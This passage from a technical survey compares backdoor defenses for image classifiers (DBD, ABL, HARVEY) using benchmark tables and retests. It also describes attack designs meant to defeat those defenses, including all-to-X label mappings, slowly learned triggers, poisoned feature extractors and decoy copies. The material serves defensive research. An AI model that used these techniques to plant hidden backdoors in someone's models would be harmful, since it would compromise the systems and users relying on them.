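| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 94.14% | 92.18% | 98.25% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.29% | 91.20% | 98.64% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label, stronger distortion | 94.82% | 91.45% | 99.19% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label, weaker distortion | 94.90% | 89.67% | 99.33% | 0.01% |
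| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 80.23% | 80.99% | 90.49% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset | Blend | 82.07% | 81.63% | 95.57% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 80.98% | 82.05% | 96.22% | 0.33% |

DBD lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on the ImageNet subset. It kept the ASR at or below 0.17% under three attacks on the face dataset VGGFace2, and still prevented the backdoor on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 20%. The results published with the original team's code, SCLBD's *DBD*, are similar, with an ASR of 0.88% for BadNets and 0.31% for Blend.

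Neural Attention Distillation, which had the advantage of a clean sample, came close to DBD on CIFAR-10 against BadNets and Blend, with attack success rates (ASR) of 1.20% and 1.51%, but its ASR against WaNet was 9.49%. On the ImageNet subset, its ASR ranged from 5.81% to 31.43%. Huang and colleagues did not compare DBD with ABL.

They also removed or replaced parts of DBD to find out which ones mattered:

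| Version of DBD on CIFAR-10 | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blend | ASR, WaNet | ASR, clean-label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor trained with labels, then the rest of DBD | 100% | 99.93% | 98.40% | 98.50% | 82–94% |
| SimCLR, then last layers trained with cross-entropy | 5.20% | 12.19% | 9.48% | 5.87% | 80–82% |
| SimCLR, then last layers trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.12% | 6.24% | 7.08% | 5.43% | 81–82% |
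| The same, then last layers retrained on the trusted half only | 4.02% | 3.70% | 5.87% | 1.44% | 77–79% |
| Full DBD | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.39% | 0.34% | 91–92% |

Most of DBD's protection comes from learning the features without labels. When the extractor had already learned the trigger from labels, the rest of DBD could not remove the backdoor, probably because the poisoned images had a low loss and kept their labels. With SimCLR features, even training with plain cross-entropy on the entire poisoned dataset left an ASR of only 5% to 12%. Some of that is ordinary error, since a classifier with 82% accuracy that spread its mistakes evenly would assign 2% of the images from other classes to the target class.

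Symmetric cross-entropy made a clear difference only against Blend, and two other losses designed to handle wrong labels worked just as well in the full method. MixMatch lowered the ASR further, but its main benefit was raising accuracy by about ten percentage points. Replacing SimCLR removes both its label-free training and its strong cropping, color distortion and blur, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

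### Why it also worked against a clean-label attack

DBD looks for labels that don't match an image's features, but in a clean-label attack every label is correct. Huang and colleagues explain that the attacker distorts the images before adding the trigger, so that to a network they resemble various other classes. Self-supervised learning therefore spreads them out in feature space, much like poisoned images that actually come from other classes. If so, DBD should be weaker against a clean-label attack that leaves the images' features intact.

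Even here, loss only weakly separated poisoned images from clean ones. Among the 1,500 images of the target class with the highest loss, 34% were poisoned, compared with 25% in the whole class. That share was 91% for BadNets and 99% for WaNet.

The choice of target class may help explain why only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images reached the trusted half. Huang and colleagues used cats (class 3 of CIFAR-10), which Wang and colleagues list among the hardest classes for networks to learn. DBD ranks all classes together by loss, so probably few images labeled as cats, poisoned or clean, had a low enough loss to qualify. A class that is easier to learn, such as airplanes, would test the defense more rigorously.

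### What it costs

Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR takes roughly four times as much computation as standard training, training the last layers takes 60% as much, and MixMatch takes twice as much. These figures are probably per epoch, since 10 epochs on a frozen extractor could hardly take 60% of the computation of a full 200-epoch run. If so, DBD's 100 epochs of SimCLR, 10 of last-layer training and 190 of MixMatch add up to about 3.9 times the computation of standard training on CIFAR-10.

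*Two Sides of the Same Coin* measured a much larger difference, with DBD taking 19.25 hours, ordinary training 0.52 and ABL 0.56. That test ran the self-supervised stage for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, which probably accounts for most of the gap.

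## Attacks that break the assumptions, and what later tests found

ABL depends on the network learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. A later attack prevents this with an ordinary trigger and a different choice of labels, and the attacker needs no control over training.

### One trigger, several target classes

In the attacks described so far, every triggered image receives the same label. In an all-to-X attack, the label also depends on what the image shows. The attacker divides the classes into X groups and gives each group its own target class, but uses the same trigger for all of them. In one two-target scheme from *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, triggered images of cats, dogs and frogs are labeled "truck", and all other triggered images are labeled "dog".

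To fit the poisoned images, the network must now both detect the square and tell a frog from a ship, which requires learning much of the ordinary task. With ten targets, where each class maps to the next one in the list, the early loss was even higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. The lowest-loss images, which ABL isolates, would therefore be mostly clean.

ABL's unlearning step probably suffers too, because the network now has several rules to unlearn instead of one.

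The researchers tested ABL on CIFAR-10 at low poisoning rates. With 0.6% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) after ABL was 68.5% for two targets and 44.1% for ten. Choosing the groups and targets more carefully raised these figures to 77.1% and 61.7%.

These results do not separate the effect of multiple targets from that of a low poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.6%, only 300 images carry the trigger, so at least 200 of the 500 images that ABL isolates must be clean, whatever the attack. The comparison includes no single-target attack at that rate. At 0.2%, with only 100 poisoned images to find, ABL should have performed even worse, yet the ASR stayed below 4%. Unlearning may have damaged the whole model, but the comparison lists only ASR, so readers cannot check this. The researchers had already reduced the learning rate for unlearning to 0.0001 because the rate in ABL's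 official code substantially lowered accuracy on clean data.

Adding targets weakens the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, a single-target attack on an undefended model had an ASR of 87.8%. The ASR was below 72% with two targets, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

The optimized version recovers some of this loss by making the task easier to learn. The attacker trains a separate model on clean data, groups classes with similar features, and gives each group a target class whose features are far from its own. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR by an average of 5.2 percentage points with two targets and 9.2 with five. Optimization also limits the attacker's choice of targets, although the researchers suggest fixing the most important pairs first and optimizing the rest.

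They did not test DBD. In principle, it should be less exposed, because its filter does not need a single target class. The label "truck" on an image of a frog conflicts with the image's features as much as the label "airplane" does.

### Triggers designed to be learned slowly

An attacker could also try to slow the learning of the backdoor directly, by designing a trigger that keeps the network uncertain. Zhu and colleagues tested this against their own defense, which adds a shortcut to the network during training to absorb the backdoor, then removes the shortcut. They assumed an attacker who has the clean dataset and knows which network the defender will use. The attacker trains a stand-in network and repeatedly adjusts a faint pattern on each poisoned image to make that network's predictions less certain.

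On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack had a success rate of 99.99% without a defense and 0% with the shortcut defense. Zhu and colleagues explain that the attacker optimized the patterns for one particular network, so they lose much of their effect when the defender trains a new one from random initial weights.

If that is right, the test is weak evidence about defenses in general, because a trigger that does not carry over to a new network might also fail against an undefended one. The 99.99% may be the figure for the stand-in network. Zhu and colleagues did not run this attack against ABL, so their results don't show whether ABL would resist it.

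### Fine-tuning a network that already has features

ABL's assumption can also fail when the attacker does nothing to break it. Many developers take a feature extractor that someone else has trained and train only a few final layers on their own data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested ABL in this setting in *Secure Transfer Learning*. They poisoned 20% of the target class in GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, then trained three new layers on that dataset using a clean extractor trained on CIFAR-10.

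With both BadNets and Blend, ABL isolated 392 images at an isolation rate of 1% and 1,960 at 5%, and none of them were poisoned. Unlearning then damaged the model without removing the backdoor. At the 1% rate, clean accuracy under BadNets fell from 77.51% to 46.70%, while the attack success rate fell only from 91.12% to 64.92%.

The loss curves show why this failed. The extractor already provided useful features, so the new layers learned clean images quickly. They learned BadNets images at about the same pace as clean ones, and Blend images more slowly.

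DBD also trains new layers on a frozen extractor and relies on much the same effect. The Blend result therefore supports DBD's assumption but contradicts ABL's.

The order changed again when the extractor contained a backdoor with the same trigger. The new layers learned poisoned images faster during the first few epochs. At an isolation rate of 5%, ABL isolated between 401 and 458 of them. With one of the two poisoned extractors, the ASR fell to 1.26%, but clean accuracy was only 17.22%. With the other, the ASR stayed at 97.96%.

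### Getting the trigger into DBD's features

DBD depends on a feature extractor that has not learned the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows that the defender will use DBD. The attacker trains an extractor like the defender's on the whole clean dataset, then adjusts the trigger so that the features of triggered images cluster together, away from the center of every ordinary class. If the defender's extractor reproduced that separate cluster, the last layers could link it to the target class.

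Huang and colleagues let the trigger cover the entire 32-by-32 image and did not require it to be hard to see. The ASR was 99.70% on an undefended model but only 1.02% with DBD. They think the trigger failed because they had optimized it for one trained extractor, and DBD trains a new one with different weights. The slow-learning attack has the same weakness, but here the trigger clearly worked on an undefended model. The result rules out one way of building such a trigger, but an attacker might do better by optimizing it across many extractors.

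Huang and colleagues also considered attacks that manipulate self-supervised learning, the label-free stage of DBD, but set them aside because they assumed the attacker cannot interfere with training. An attacker may not need to, since Zhang and colleagues list poisoned pre-training data as one way to plant a backdoor in an extractor. DBD trains its extractor on the dataset that the attacker supplies, so this attack fits its threat model.

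If it worked, the later stages would probably not repair the damage, just as they did not when the extractor had learned the trigger from labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test DBD because their setting assumes a user who lacks the resources to train a whole extractor, so their experiments do not show whether data poisoning alone could plant a trigger that survives the full procedure.

### Two retests with conflicting results

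The most serious evidence against DBD comes from attacks that already existed when Huang and colleagues designed it. Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABL and DBD against six attacks in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, and Zhu and colleagues tested both defenses against ten. Each team was promoting a rival defense. The table shows the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Attack | ABL, Zhao and Wressnegger | ABL, Zhu and colleagues | DBD, Zhao and Wressnegger | DBD, Zhu and colleagues |
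|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37% | 0.70% | 14.65% | 3.06% |
| Trojan | 1.24% | Not tested | 99.99% | Not tested |
| Blend | 6.59% | 7.04% | 99.91% | 3.78% |
| Clean-label | 0.84% | 2.68% | 100% | 14.88% |
| Input-aware | 6.32% | 94.21% | 83.23% | 17.56% |
| WaNet | 55.81% | 19.93% | 15.27% | 0.11% |

ABL consistently worked well in the retests against BadNets, Blend and the older clean-label attack. The retest results conflict completely for DBD against Blend and for ABL against the input-aware attack. Differences this large suggest that the implementation or settings matter as much as the method.

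Zhao and Wressnegger changed several settings from the original DBD paper. They poisoned 10% of the training images for most attacks instead of 5%, ran self-supervised learning for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, and chose airplanes as the target class instead of cats, which are harder to learn. Zhu and colleagues also used a 10% poisoning rate and the airplane class, so those two changes can't explain why the two retests disagree. The longer self-supervised stage may have given the extractor more opportunity to learn the trigger, but Zhao and Wressnegger did not test a shorter one.

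Their comparison also gave ABL an advantage. They tried six values of its loss threshold, from 0 to 0.5, and reported the best result for each attack, but ran DBD with its default settings. A real defender could not choose a threshold this way because they cannot measure the ASR.

DBD's filter performed much worse in this retest than in the original experiments by Huang and colleagues. Under BadNets, about 730 of the 25,000 trusted images carried the trigger, compared with 8 originally. Under Blend, 11.61% of the trusted images were poisoned, a higher share than in the dataset as a whole.

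The results were worse still on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. With a ResNet-34, all six attacks still had an ASR of 100% after DBD. ABL reduced the ASR to 1.68% or less for five attacks, but Blend's was still 99.99%. Average clean accuracy fell from about 57% to 47% with ABL and to 51% with DBD.

Zhao and Wressnegger attribute DBD's failure to the difficulty of learning clean features on this dataset, which mixes the losses of clean and poisoned images. Mixing alone doesn't explain the result under BadNets, where only 45 of the 10,000 poisoned images ended up in the untrusted half. If the losses were merely mixed, the filter would be little better than a random split, which would have put about 5,000 there. Poisoned images instead tended to have lower losses than clean ones, as they do in ABL.

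The size of the target class may be part of the reason. In Tiny-ImageNet, a 10% poisoning rate adds about 10,000 wrongly labeled images to a class that normally has 500. When the frozen features contain little information about what an image shows, the target class is a good guess for almost any image, so poisoned images get a low loss even if the extractor never learned the trigger. In the 30-class ImageNet subset that Huang and colleagues used, poisoned images outnumbered genuine members of the target class by only about 1.5 to 1.

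This cannot be the whole explanation, because DBD also failed against the clean-label attack, which adds no images to the target class. Zhu and colleagues also tested DBD on CIFAR-100, where a 10% poisoning rate adds about ten times the target class's normal number of images. DBD reduced the ASR for BadNets to 0.21%, but the ASR was still 99.70% for Blend and 96.07% for WaNet. ABL did well against all three, but its ASR for SIG, the sine-wave attack, was still 97.61%.

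ABL's results also depend heavily on the network. On GTSRB, Zhao and Wressnegger measured an ASR of 5.56% for WaNet with WideResNet-16-1, the small network from ABL's original CIFAR-10 tests, but 99.92% with ResNet-18. For Blend, the ASRs were 31.67% and 97.70%.

Neither method defended well against newer clean-label attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and measured an ASR of 41.73% with ABL and 73.58% with DBD. For PCBA, an attack from 2025, the figures were 62.45% and 87.14%.

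DBD was also much slower than ABL in both retests. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the longer self-supervised stage, it took 114.13 hours, compared with 3.19 for ordinary training and 3.48 for ABL. Zhu and colleagues measured a smaller gap with WideResNet-16-1 on CIFAR-10, where DBD took about 13 times as long as ordinary training.

### HARVEY: learning the backdoor on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger first tried to repair DBD by ranking images with reverse cross-entropy alone. This lowered the attack success rate to 8.26% for one of the three attacks tested but left it at 53.25% and 96.83% for the other two. Their own defense, HARVEY, instead trains a model to be as good as possible at the backdoor and as bad as possible at everything else, then uses that model to sort the data.

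HARVEY begins with 20 epochs of ordinary training and treats the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspicious. It then trains a new model, called the reference model, over 20 rounds. Each round has 10 epochs of learning the suspicious images and one epoch of unlearning the others. The learning epochs use ABL's local gradient ascent, but with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.5.

After each round, HARVEY sorts the whole dataset again. Reverse cross-entropy runs from 0 to a fixed maximum, and HARVEY splits the data at the midpoint, so an image counts as suspicious if the model gives its label a probability above one half. HARVEY then trains the next round on the most suspicious half of that group, plus a few images from any class that is nearly absent.

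By the last round, the model is so biased toward the target class that it also flags most of that class's clean images. HARVEY recovers them with the reference model from the first round, which can still distinguish clean images from poisoned ones. It then discards the images that are still flagged and trains a new model normally on the rest.

HARVEY returns to deleting suspected images, but it missed very few poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it found between 98.54% and 100% of them. It did worst against WaNet, where it missed about 73 of 5,000, too few to create a working backdoor in that test. But it also discarded clean images, including roughly 4,000 under BadNets along with the 5,000 poisoned ones.

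| Dataset and network | Highest ASR, ABL | Highest ASR, DBD | Highest ASR, HARVEY | Largest loss of clean accuracy, HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 10.27% | 100% | 1.83% | 1.46 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 55.81% | 100% | 1.22% | 0.73 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 99.99% | 100% | 0.48% | 0.38 points |

HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, just under twice as long as ordinary training. When the dataset contained no poisoned images, HARVEY lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.30 percentage points across the datasets and networks tested.

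Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean airplane picture. The network learns these copies very quickly, and the attacker hopes HARVEY will isolate them instead of the poisoned images. The ASR stayed at or below 2.57%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88.12% and 92.34%.

This attack adds a decoy but leaves the poisoned images as easy to learn as before. HARVEY's first split relies on the same assumption as ABL. An all-to-X attack with ten targets breaks that assumption, so the first reference model might specialize in clean images instead of poisoned ones. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY with each of CIFAR-10's ten classes as the target, but only one at a time.
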